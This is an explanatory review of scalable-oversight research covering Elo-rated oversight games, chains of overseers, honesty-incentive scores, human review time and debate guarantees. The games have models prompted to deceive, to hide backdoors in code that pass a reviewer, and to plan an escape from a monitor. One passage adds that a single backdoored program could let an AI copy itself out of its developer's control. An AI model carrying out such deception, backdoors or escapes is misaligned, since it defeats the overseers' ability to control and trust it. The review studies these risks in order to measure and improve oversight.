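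### The four oversight games

The slopes turned out very different in the four games that the researchers tested.

| Game | The Guard wins if | Guards' slope | Houdinis' slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | the villagers vote out the hidden enemy | Positive, the steeper of the two | Positive |
| Debate | the judge picks the true answer | Positive | Near zero |
| Backdoor Code | no hidden flaw gets past the reviewer | Nearly flat | Steep |
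| Wargames | the monitor stops an AI from escaping | Positive | Shallow or flat |

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as Guards. They talk and vote to expel the one secret Mafia member, who removes a villager each night. Performance in both roles rose roughly linearly with general rating, and it rose faster for the villagers. Engels and colleagues tested only this line-up and warn that other line-ups could change the slopes, for instance if several Mafia members colluded or villagers of different abilities helped one another.

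Each debate ran for three rounds, and the judge could not see any source article. The researchers drew 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The pattern was similar on a reading-comprehension set and on a set of logic puzzles, though the results on the puzzles were noisier. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the strength of the judge or the debaters made little difference. So even the finding that debate favours the overseer depends on the questions.

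The rules may explain the flat line for debaters. Both debaters count as Houdinis, even though one is defending the truth, so a more capable model argues better on both sides and the two improvements may cancel out. Debate is supposed to work this way, but it depends on the debaters really opposing each other. The researchers note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

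Backdoor Code uses 225 competition-level programming problems with working solutions. The Houdini changes a solution so that it still passes a set of hidden tests but fails on one particular input, which the Houdini must name. It has up to five attempts to produce such a backdoor and loses if none works. The Guard then reviews the program five times, and the majority verdict counts.

Here the Houdinis' ratings were below the Guards' but rose much more steeply. Engels and colleagues warn that a future model could therefore be better at hiding flaws than at finding them. Part of the Guards' present advantage comes from their opponents' failures rather than their own skill as reviewers. Models of every capability level often failed to write a valid backdoor, and each failure counts as a win for the Guard. These easy wins should disappear as models get better at programming, which may be one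 reason the Houdinis' ratings rose so steeply.

Wargames is set at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. One model plays the company's AI, which is told to escape, and another plays the monitor that has to contain it. Each month of the story, both submit five actions to a narrator, which decides what happens. The narrator is always Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the outcome depends on one fairly small model's judgment of what is plausible. Models with higher general ratings did clearly better as the monitor but only slightly better as the escaping AI. The researchers suspected a fault in the game and tried limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be stricter, but the result hardly changed. They also point out that planning a breakout in a story is very different from carrying one out.

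A limitation of all four games is that the researchers prompted the Houdinis to deceive instead of training them to. They would have preferred training, but many of the models were proprietary and outsiders could not retrain them. A prompt may not bring out a model's full ability to deceive. If this shortfall is larger in more capable models, the Houdinis' true slopes are steeper than the fitted ones. Some models also declined to play, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused Wargames so often that the researchers left it out.

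### Chains of overseers

Several AI developers hope to supervise very capable systems in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the system the developers care about. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and they use their ratings to estimate how often it would work.

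They divide the general gap between the first Guard and the target Houdini into n equal steps. At each step, the two general ratings fix the two game ratings, and the Elo formula turns these into the Guard's chance of winning. Every step must succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product:

P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each step easier for the Guard, because it faces a Houdini closer to its own level, but each added step is also another chance to fail. The best number of steps depends on which effect is larger.

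Suppose both slopes are 1 in a game. The target Houdini is 400 general points above the first Guard, but the two have the same game rating because the game favours Guards. A single step therefore has a 50% chance of success. For convenience, the shared game rating is set to zero.

With two steps, the first Guard oversees a Houdini that is only 200 general points above it. This Houdini is 200 points below the target, so with a slope of 1 its game rating is −200. The Guard leads by 200 and wins 76% of the time. The model it has overseen then becomes the next Guard, with a game rating of +200 because it is 200 general points above the first Guard. It faces the target, which is rated zero, and again has a 76% chance of winning. The chain succeeds with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58.

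| Steps | General gap at each step | Guard's lead in the game | Chance at each step | Chance for the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 0.52 |

Two steps are best here. The chain's advantage over direct oversight is eight percentage points, and it still fails 42% of the time.

When a game gives Guards no advantage, a chain of steps is less likely to succeed than a single step. If a Guard and a Houdini with the same general rating are evenly matched, again with slopes of 1 and a 400-point gap, one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each has a 24% chance of success, and both succeed less than 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in this case.

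They also worked out the best number of steps, n, when the game overwhelmingly favours Guards. Failures are then rare, so the chance that the chain fails is close to the sum of the chances of failure at each step. With slopes of 1, this sum is proportional to n × 10^(Δ/(400n)), where Δ is the general gap. It is smallest when n = Δ × ln(10) / 400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

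One of their counterintuitive results is that a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the target's game rating stays fixed. In the example above, doubling the gap to 800 points raises the best achievable chance of successful oversight from 0.58 to 0.88, using five steps. The target now needs 800 extra points of general capability just to match the first Guard at the game, so every Houdini between them is weaker and easier to oversee. In practice, nobody can widen the general gap while holding the target's game rating fixed, because a more capable target is also a better player if Houdinis improve with capability.

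The multiplication rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the steps are independent, but a trick that fools one Guard might well fool the next, especially if one company built both. The researchers acknowledge that such dependencies could compound errors or reduce them, and that their experiments tested only single steps. The second assumption is that a Houdini that loses a game becomes a trustworthy Guard. Catching a flaw in one program does not make the model that wrote it trustworthy, so a real chain would need some further procedure, such as retraining, before that model could serve as a Guard.

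### Estimated success rates

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four games, using the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each. For a target 400 general points above the first Guard, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chain succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, although a judge who tossed a coin would already reach 50%. The rates fall further as the gap between overseer and overseen grows. In three of the games, the best number of steps rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, however, two steps are best only over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, the steep Houdini line gives the overseen system the advantage, and a single step is the least bad choice.

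Backdoor Code also shows why current results can mislead. Guards had the higher ratings among the models tested, so a team that looked only at its own experiments might conclude that reviewers were winning. The 10% estimate comes from extrapolating the steep line to a Houdini stronger than any the researchers had observed.

All four estimates involve this kind of extrapolation. The strongest model was 274 general points above the weakest, so no pair tested had a gap of 400. The calculation also assumes that the lines continue straight. The true success rates could be higher if Houdinis reached a plateau first, and lower if Guards did. The estimates are best read as consequences of the fitted lines and an explicit model, which other researchers can test by repeating the games with stronger systems.

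### Comparison with aviation and nuclear power

The researchers want such numbers mainly because other dangerous technologies already have them. They cite American safety targets of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for a nuclear reactor. Arguments for chains of overseers had mostly been qualitative. A developer could describe how such a chain would work, but had no estimate of how often it would fail.

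The games do badly against those limits, with estimated failure rates at a 400-point gap ranging from 48% for Debate to 91% for Wargames. Under the Elo formula, a Guard would need a lead of about 1,600 points to lose only one game in 10,000.

Experiments could not easily confirm a lead that large. A Guard that won 100 games in a row might still have a true failure rate of around 3%, so checking a rate of one in 10,000 directly would take tens of thousands of games. Researchers could instead infer the rate from ratings, but that estimate would depend on the Elo formula holding in a range where they had almost no data. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can check their figures against many millions of hours of flying.

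The units differ as well. The aviation limit is a rate per hour and the nuclear limit a rate per year, whereas a chain of overseers has a chance of failure each time somebody runs it. Engels and colleagues suggest a way to connect them. If developers run a chain at regular intervals of length τ, and each run has probability p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after time t is:

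P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

They define the control half-life as the time at which this chance reaches 50%. With one run a year, the half-life would be about 13 months at the 48% failure rate from Debate and about 6,900 years at a failure rate of one in 10,000. Developers can lengthen the half-life by making each run safer or by running the risky procedure less often.

The researchers don't claim that their present figures measure this risk, since losing a game of Mafia is not the same as losing control of an AI. They hope that others will apply the method to more realistic settings, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and the tests used in AI control, and that the results will give some indication of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who according to a perhaps apocryphal story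 estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Experts' guesses for AI range from negligible to more likely than not, so even a rough measurement would be valuable.

### How much of the field the scale could cover

The scale fits any protocol that one side can win, such as debate. It would also fit consultancy, with the judge as the Guard and the consultant as the Houdini. In principle, it can cover protocols with no judge and no question to answer, such as monitoring a programming agent. PGR is awkward to apply to those because it requires a score for the same task under perfect supervision.

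Training methods are harder to include because it is hard to define a win. Engels and colleagues chose to study only protocols that need no training. They suggest treating fine-tuning on weak labels as another game and rating models at it, but left that for later work. A student trained on a weak teacher's labels isn't the teacher's opponent, and both succeed when the student gets more answers right. Researchers could say the Guard wins if the student answers correctly, beats its teacher, or recovers more than half the gap, but each rule would give different ratings. AI feedback raises the same problem, because the model that supplies the feedback isn't competing with anyone.

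A win also counts the same whatever its margin. A judge's choice of the true answer counts as one win whether the judge barely prefers that answer or is certain of it, and missing a harmless backdoor counts as the same loss for the Guard as missing a disastrous one.

### A scaling law for teachers and students

Weak-to-strong training has a different kind of scaling law, which relates a model's error to the amount of data it trains on. In many settings, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of training examples and a larger γ means the error falls faster as data is added. A hundred times as much data divides the error by about 3 if γ is 1/4, and by 10 if γ is 1/2.

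A student can beat its teacher without having a better exponent. For example, its error might be two thirds of the teacher's however much data they both have. If the student does have a better exponent, its advantage grows with the data, and eventually the teacher's error is many times larger. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when a student can have a better exponent, using a model simple enough to analyze exactly.

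In random feature regression, the computer applies many fixed, randomly chosen functions to each input. It then learns only how much weight to give each function, with a penalty on large weights. The teacher learns from noisy examples of the true answer. The student has its own random functions and penalty, and learns only from fresh inputs that the teacher has labelled. The researchers derived a formula for the student's error and compared its exponent with that of the teacher's error.

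If the teacher's penalty and size were already the best possible, the student cannot improve on the exponent. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the main source of the teacher's error. If the teacher mostly fitted the noise in its examples, a student with the right size and penalty can always achieve a better exponent. If the error comes mainly from the teacher being too rigid to capture the true pattern, the student can improve the exponent in some settings but not in others.

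Wu and colleagues found that in some cases the student reaches the best exponent any method could achieve, even though the teacher's error never falls to zero, however much data it has. In an earlier result for plain linear regression, without a penalty, training on a teacher's labels could reduce the error but not improve the exponent. The results differ because of the penalty and the large number of features.

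This law predicts error from the amount of data, while the Elo curves predict wins from a leaderboard rating, so they share no variable even though both link a weaker party to a stronger one. The student in the regression model also cannot work against its teacher. It fits whatever labels it receives and improves only by averaging or smoothing out the teacher's mistakes, whereas a Houdini's rating measures how well a model exploits its overseer's mistakes.

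## Scoring the incentive a method gives for honesty

Performance gap recovered and Elo ratings are both based on how often oversight gets the right result. In April 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argued that researchers should instead compare how much more reward the overseen model, or agent, earns by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. They call this the agent score difference (ASD). They reasoned that when developers train a model with an oversight protocol, they reward it for answers that the overseer accepts, and training makes such answers more common.

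### Why not judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a strong model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would have been right just as often. The researchers expect this to beat any real protocol with a weak judge. But OpenTrust involves no oversight, and a model that began to lie would earn the same reward as before.

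People in one experiment may have behaved a little like this judge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the sandwiching data of Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But part of the gain may also have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, which takes no skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

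Accuracy also needs a baseline, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider the obvious one, the same judge working alone, too weak. If the debaters can read an article that the judge can't see, hearing the debate gives the judge extra information, and it isn't clear how to adjust for that. Earlier researchers therefore compared debate with consultancy, assigning the consultant a side at random. This is also a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues had noted, because a win for debate only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

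Letting the consultant choose its own side creates a different problem, because the result then depends on how honest today's models are. A judge who believes everything the consultant says is right 50% of the time when the consultant's side is assigned at random, and over 90% of the time when a consultant like Claude 3.5 Sonnet chooses its own side.

Recchia and colleagues point out that random assignment lets researchers study right and wrong advice with equal statistical power. They used the free version in their own experiments to test whether people who know a model's actual answer defer to it. They found even this simple baseline hard to beat reliably.

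### Defining the score

For a question with one true and one false answer, the definition is:

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for it. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. If the ASD is zero, the agent earns the same reward for arguing for either answer, and if it is negative, the agent earns more by arguing for the false one.

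The two probabilities add up to 1.4 because they come from separate runs. In one run, the judge hears a case for the true answer and becomes 80% sure of it. In the other, the judge starts afresh, hears a case for the false answer and becomes 60% sure of that. Within each run, the judge's probabilities for the two answers sum to one. The OpenTrust judge gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer it hears a case for, so its ASD is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, however honest the model is.

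Debate is a special case when two identical debaters argue simultaneously. The debaters defend both answers whichever side the agent takes, so the judge reads the same transcript in both runs. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the ASD is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. For this kind of debate, the ASD is the judge's score in another form.

The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge ever gives an answer a probability of zero, so in practice the researchers prefer a version that uses the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which gives 0.4 in the first example and can range from −2 to 2. The two versions can rank protocols differently, so a common scale would have to specify one of them. If p(true) is 0.9 and p(false) is 0.5, the logarithmic version gives 0.59 and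 the Brier version gives 0.8. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, the results are 1.39 and 0.6. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a measure similar to the Brier version for yes/no verdicts.

### Covering different methods with one measure

ASD needs only a rule that turns the agent's behavior into a reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues apply ASD to debate, consultancy and two simpler protocols.

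- With an unaided judge, the judge answers without hearing from the agent, and the agent earns more the more probable the judge finds its answer. This represents supervised learning, in which a model learns to match labels.
- In what they call propaganda, the judge reads one argument for one answer and reports how probable that answer is. This is a simplified form of RLHF, with the probability as the rating. Unlike in consultancy, the judge can't ask questions.

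The ASD is broader than the Elo approach, which had trouble defining a win for training methods. It also removes the objection to using the unaided judge as a baseline, because the researchers now treat the unaided judge as a training method that rewards a model for repeating what its supervisor already believes. But when the unaided judge is compared with simultaneous debate, the ASD mostly changes how the results are interpreted. For both protocols, it depends only on how probable the judge finds the true answer, as an ordinary accuracy score does. The ASD makes a real difference for consultancy and propaganda, where the judge's belief depends on which side the agent takes.

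Weak-to-strong training fits this kind of score less well. It rewards a student for matching its teacher's labels, so its ASD is that of the unaided teacher. Researchers use the method because students often do better than their teachers, and an incentive score doesn't measure that improvement.

### Estimating what happens with stronger agents

An ASD describes only the agents in the experiment. To look for a trend, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define a companion measure of how good an agent is at earning reward, the expected agent score (EAS):

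EAS = q × ln p(true) + (1 − q) × ln p(false)

In this formula, q is the chance that the agent argues for the true answer. Setting it to one half reproduces the random assignment of earlier experiments. The researchers instead let it depend on the incentive:

q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

The parameter β sets how closely the agent follows the reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the agent argues for the truth 57% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 0.1. If protocols have a higher ASD with agents that have a higher EAS, the incentive for honesty may grow as models improve. A third measure, the expected judge score, uses the same weights to estimate how accurate the judge's beliefs would be if agents responded to the incentive in this way.

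### The experiment

The researchers tested these ideas on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each. The researchers told it to make conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic ones, because some agents had a calculator. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without it. Debate and consultancy each had four versions that differed in the number of turns and in who spoke when.

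| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score | Change in ASD per point of EAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 | 0.674 to 1.960 |
| Unaided judge | 1.235 | −0.238 | Not applicable |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 | 12.063 |
| Consultancy | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 | −7.164 to 6.822 |

All scores use the Brier version with β set to 1, and an expected judge score closer to zero is better. Half the ASD is the average lead in the judge's belief that a truthful agent has over a lying one. That lead is 62 percentage points for the unaided judge, 68 to 71 for debate and only 14 to 18 for consultancy. Debate did best, but only modestly better than the unaided judge, and the researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative. Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke in turn or simultaneously made a clear difference.

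The most surprising result is that consultancy ranked below the unaided judge. Agents earned high scores in consultancy whichever answer they defended, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that questioning the agent had made the judge easier to manipulate. But the gap between propaganda and consultancy may come partly from the wording of the prompts. Consultants were told that neither their answer nor their arguments had to be correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Agents in debate and propaganda had to argue as well as they could for their assigned answer, but their prompts didn't explicitly permit bad arguments.

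The ranking also depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-4o mini was already good at grade-school mathematics, so the unaided judge had a high ASD. On questions far beyond its ability, which are the kind scalable oversight is meant for, the judge would have to guess, and its unaided ASD would be zero. Consultancy could then rank above the unaided judge, even with a score of 0.3.

Human judges may also respond differently from GPT-4o mini. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an adviser who argued for an answer they had not chosen. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. If these rates stand in for the judge's beliefs, the ASD is 0.21 for GPT-5 and 0.68 for the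 human advisers, so GPT-5 was more persuasive but had less to gain from arguing for the truth. However, the gap in persuasion rates between true and false answers did not differ significantly between GPT-5 and the human advisers.

An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that conversation itself is harmful. When participants received no feedback on their answers, a model that chatted with them persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. A hint that only named an answer persuaded them 25% of the time when the answer was true and 32% when it was false. In this experiment, conversation helped people tell true answers from false ones, but the hints contained no argument, so the experiment did not test propaganda against consultancy.

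### How far the trend can be trusted

ASD rose with EAS in all four versions of debate. The researchers took this as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. They add that the result does not guarantee this for superhuman models.

Five agents are too few to support much extrapolation. The consultancy slopes range from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the version. The slope for propaganda (feedback on a single argument) is at least six times the slope for any version of debate. Taken literally, the lines imply that propaganda would overtake debate as agents improved, but the researchers do not draw that conclusion.

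The definitions also affect the trend. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, ASD and EAS both depend on the judge's probability for the true answer. In the logarithmic version, raising this probability from 0.8 to 0.9 raises ASD from 1.39 to 2.20. It also raises EAS from −0.50 to −0.33 when β is set to 1, but lowers it from −0.92 to −1.20 when q is fixed at one half. A positive slope therefore depends partly on how the researchers weighted the two answers.

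Earlier work from the same project, *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, found no such trend. It also used 100 GSM8K questions, with four judges and seven debaters, and measured judge accuracy. Debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The change of measure can't easily explain the different results, since ASD and the judge's score are equivalent for simultaneous debate. The choice of models or the calculator may explain more of the difference.

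### Known answers and acted lies

Researchers need an answer key to compute ASD because they must know which run contains the lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that a protocol may do well only in domains where such a key exists. They suggest that the framework could extend beyond true and false answers by giving each possible behaviour a value, such as a quality rating. That would cover more tasks, but someone would still have to supply the values.

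*Synthetic scalable oversight* (2026) addresses the related problem that a protocol may reward honesty on small problems but not on superhuman ones. It proposes generating random networks of linked claims, of any size and with known truth values, and training tiny agents inside them. The method's developers have so far tried it only on ways of rewarding agents that prove theorems together. They consider a realistic distribution of networks the most important part and the hardest to get right.

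ASD also requires models that can lie on request. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say their results assume that current models can simulate honest and dishonest behaviour "reasonably well". If a prompted liar is less convincing than a real one, p(false) is too low and the protocol looks better than it is.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a handicap in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. They recorded four models' positions on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, then had the models argue both sides. The models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own position. In separate comparisons, though, another model rated their arguments for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant, so poor writing alone does not explain the handicap.

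Carro and colleagues also point out that lying means defending something one believes to be false. An answer key can't show what an agent believes. If a model believes a wrong answer, ASD counts its honest argument for that answer as a lie, so strictly speaking, it measures the incentive to be correct.

Lies that models tell on instruction may also differ internally from lies they tell unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained classifiers to detect deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, but those trained on instructed deception did less well on the spontaneous kind. These results measure how well classifiers detect lies, so they don't show which kind of lie would fool a judge more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*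 (2026) describes a test closer to unprompted lying, which first checks that an agent knows the relevant facts, then records how often the agent lies to a customer and how often the customer notices.

### From incentive to behaviour

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues score the reward a method gives for honesty rather than how models currently behave, because models that are honest now may not stay that way. A high ASD therefore does not show that training will produce an honest model.

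In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models in a form of debate whose rewards, in theory, favour honesty. One model broke a claim into smaller claims, another estimated how likely each was to be true, and a stronger model checked the last claim they reached. The first model's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and the second never became reliably better at estimating. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn. Their evidence is weak because most of the work used models with one billion parameters, whose smaller claims often had little to do with the original. The first model also barely changed during training, so it had hardly begun to respond to any incentive.

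Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* gives a clearer example. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and kept the ones that a weaker judge rated highest, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. On programming problems, choosing the top-rated of up to 20 solutions raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On a set of visual puzzles, the same selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

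An average ASD can hide a few wrong answers that score higher than correct ones. Suppose a judge gives correct programs 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.6, but gives one wrong program in twenty a score of 0.99. The average favours honesty, yet a model under enough pressure to score highly will learn to write that one program. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose that later work also report the worst ASD a protocol produces, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer might be enough for an AI to copy itself out of its developer's control.

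## The case for several measures instead of one

Critics of a single scale have based arguments on three limitations shared by performance gap recovered (PGR), Elo ratings and the agent score difference. These measures leave out how much of the overseer's time a method takes. They mostly average over the questions and models in a test, so they give no bound on how badly a method might do against a new model. They also need tasks with known answers.

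### The cost of human time

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that discussions of oversight tend to concentrate on a less important case, an AI whose actions are too subtle for any human to understand. Shlegeris expects the more central problem to be an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but only with more work than anyone has time for. On this view, oversight methods reduce the human time needed to make good judgements. Researchers should therefore compare them by the Pareto frontier of quality against human time, which is the best quality of oversight available for each amount of time.

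Developers will have to oversee many actions, so they can't spend close to the project's whole budget on any one of them. Shlegeris also thinks much of the risk comes from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. Such a model could hardly hide a dangerous action from a team that spent its entire budget investigating it, but it might well hide one from a reviewer with a few minutes. Shlegeris accepts that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions.

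In the comments, a reader asked what it would mean to understand one action. A maze-solving AI's left turn, for example, makes little sense apart from the whole route. Someone replied with the case of an AI that fixes a bug and submits the new code. A reviewer who knows the purpose of the change, the tests and some of the surrounding code can rate the fix and look for vulnerabilities. Shlegeris added that the reviewer doesn't need to know the best solution, only how good the submitted one is. Quality in this sense is close to judge accuracy.

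Suppose reviewers can check an AI's code changes in either of two ways. With method A, a second model points to the most suspicious line. With method B, two models hold a long debate about the change.

| Correct verdicts | One minute per change | One hour per change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer alone | 60% | 76% |
| Method A | 80% | 82% |
| Method B | 65% | 94% |

A team with 100 hours of reviewing time a day and 6,000 changes to check has one minute for each. It gets 4,800 correct verdicts with method A and 3,900 with method B. If the AI makes only 100 changes a day, the team can spend an hour on each, and it gets 82 correct verdicts with method A and 94 with method B. A single ranking that ignores time will be wrong for one of these workloads. With a perfect score as the ceiling, method A has a PGR of 0.5 at one minute and 0.25 at one hour, while method B has 0.125 and 0.75. Method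 B has the higher average, but only because the average gives both time budgets equal weight.

Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of verdicts a team can produce in a given time, from latency, the time each verdict takes to arrive. If 100 reviewers each spend an hour reviewing a different change, they finish one every 36 seconds on average, but each change still waits an hour. Hiring more reviewers would raise throughput without shortening that wait. The delay matters when agents can't continue until someone approves their actions, and when developers train a model continuously on its latest behaviour.

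Most published results give only one point on such a curve, as the reading test by Bowman and colleagues did with its five-minute limit. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much human review AI systems need to reach a given accuracy. It tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a human reviewer. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, though the two are almost equally accurate alone.

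### How to spend a labelling budget

Shlegeris wanted research on whether developers should buy many cheap labels or fewer good ones, and on how the answer changes with model size. Mallen and Belrose tested this with a fixed budget in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. These prices are notional, since labels for the hard problems they have in mind would cost far more.

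A model with half a billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B first on weak labels and then on high-quality ones, and varied how much of the budget went to each. They used two-answer versions of language benchmarks, as Burns and colleagues had.

On average across five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64. At $256 and $512, a mixture did better than either kind alone, and from $1,024 it was best to buy only high-quality labels. Weak labels are accurate enough to improve the strong model, but each extra one helps less, so eventually a dollar spent on high-quality labels brings more improvement.

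Mallen and Belrose also compared several training methods on three of the tasks. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached within a budget.

| Accuracy (%) | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labels, then high-quality ones | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Same, with two examples in each prompt | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Same as the first row, with high-quality labels only where the model is least certain | 60 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
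| Same as the first row, with a confidence loss | 59 | 69 | 76 | 82 | 86 |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Adding two examples to the prompt gave the best results at most budgets. At $257, buying high-quality labels for the questions the model was least certain about scored two points higher, but that lead is within the margin of error. That method is also slower, because labelling can't begin until the first stage of training has finished, and the table doesn't show this delay. The confidence loss, which worked well for Burns and colleagues on language tasks, never helped here.

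PGR experiments use correct labels only to measure the floor and the ceiling, while Mallen and Belrose let part of the labeling budget go to correct labels. In their best mixture at $257, about 90% of the labels were weak, but these took only about half the money because each cost a tenth as much as a correct one. A standard PGR comparison therefore leaves out an option open to any developer who can afford even a hundred or so correct labels.

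Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a set of exam questions, 1,024 high-quality labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. This fits Shlegeris's suggestion that a few very expensive labels may be the best way to train powerful models. But the comparison covers only three models, and OpenAI's service may have trained GPT-4o mini differently from the others. The study also assumed prices for labels instead of measuring human reviewers' time.

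### Guarantees against any strategy

Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, agreed with Shlegeris in the comments and linked to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) as the purest example of the quantitative view. This theoretical paper proves that human raters can check a very long piece of work by judging only a small, fixed number of its steps.

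In the protocol, model A carries out the work in small written steps, model B may stop it at any step that looks wrong, and human raters judge only that step. For example, A might be reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and have to exclude any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For one study, A predicts that 75% of raters would see such a flaw. If B objects, raters examine the study. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%; otherwise B wins.

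Under the guarantee, an honest A gets a true claim accepted with a probability of at least 60%, and an honest B keeps a false claim's probability of acceptance to at most 40%. Both limits hold regardless of the dishonest model's strategy or computing power. They would therefore cover a scheming model, for which Radhakrishnan's proposal needed a separate test.

These limits are guaranteed for each debate separately, so a team can run 101 independent debates, take the majority verdict and be right about 98% of the time. The 76% accuracy of the model judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues looks stronger, but it is an average over particular debaters and questions. A judge in that experiment might lose every time to a trick that none of those debaters used, and repeating the debate would not help.

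This holds only if the honest model predicts human judgements accurately, a person with enough time could check the whole argument step by step, and the result doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in the judgements. Suppose a contract fails if any one of its 1,000 clauses fails. If the chance that raters approve each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the whole contract passes falls to 37%. When raters' answers vary at random, the number of judgements the protocol needs grows with the square of this sensitivity, and for such a contract it could exceed the number of clauses.

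Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong, or when no argument exists that a person could check in full. Some dishonest arguments, called obfuscated arguments, are easy to produce but would take impractically long to refute. Irving's comment cited them as a case where the resources required are no longer the only difficulty.

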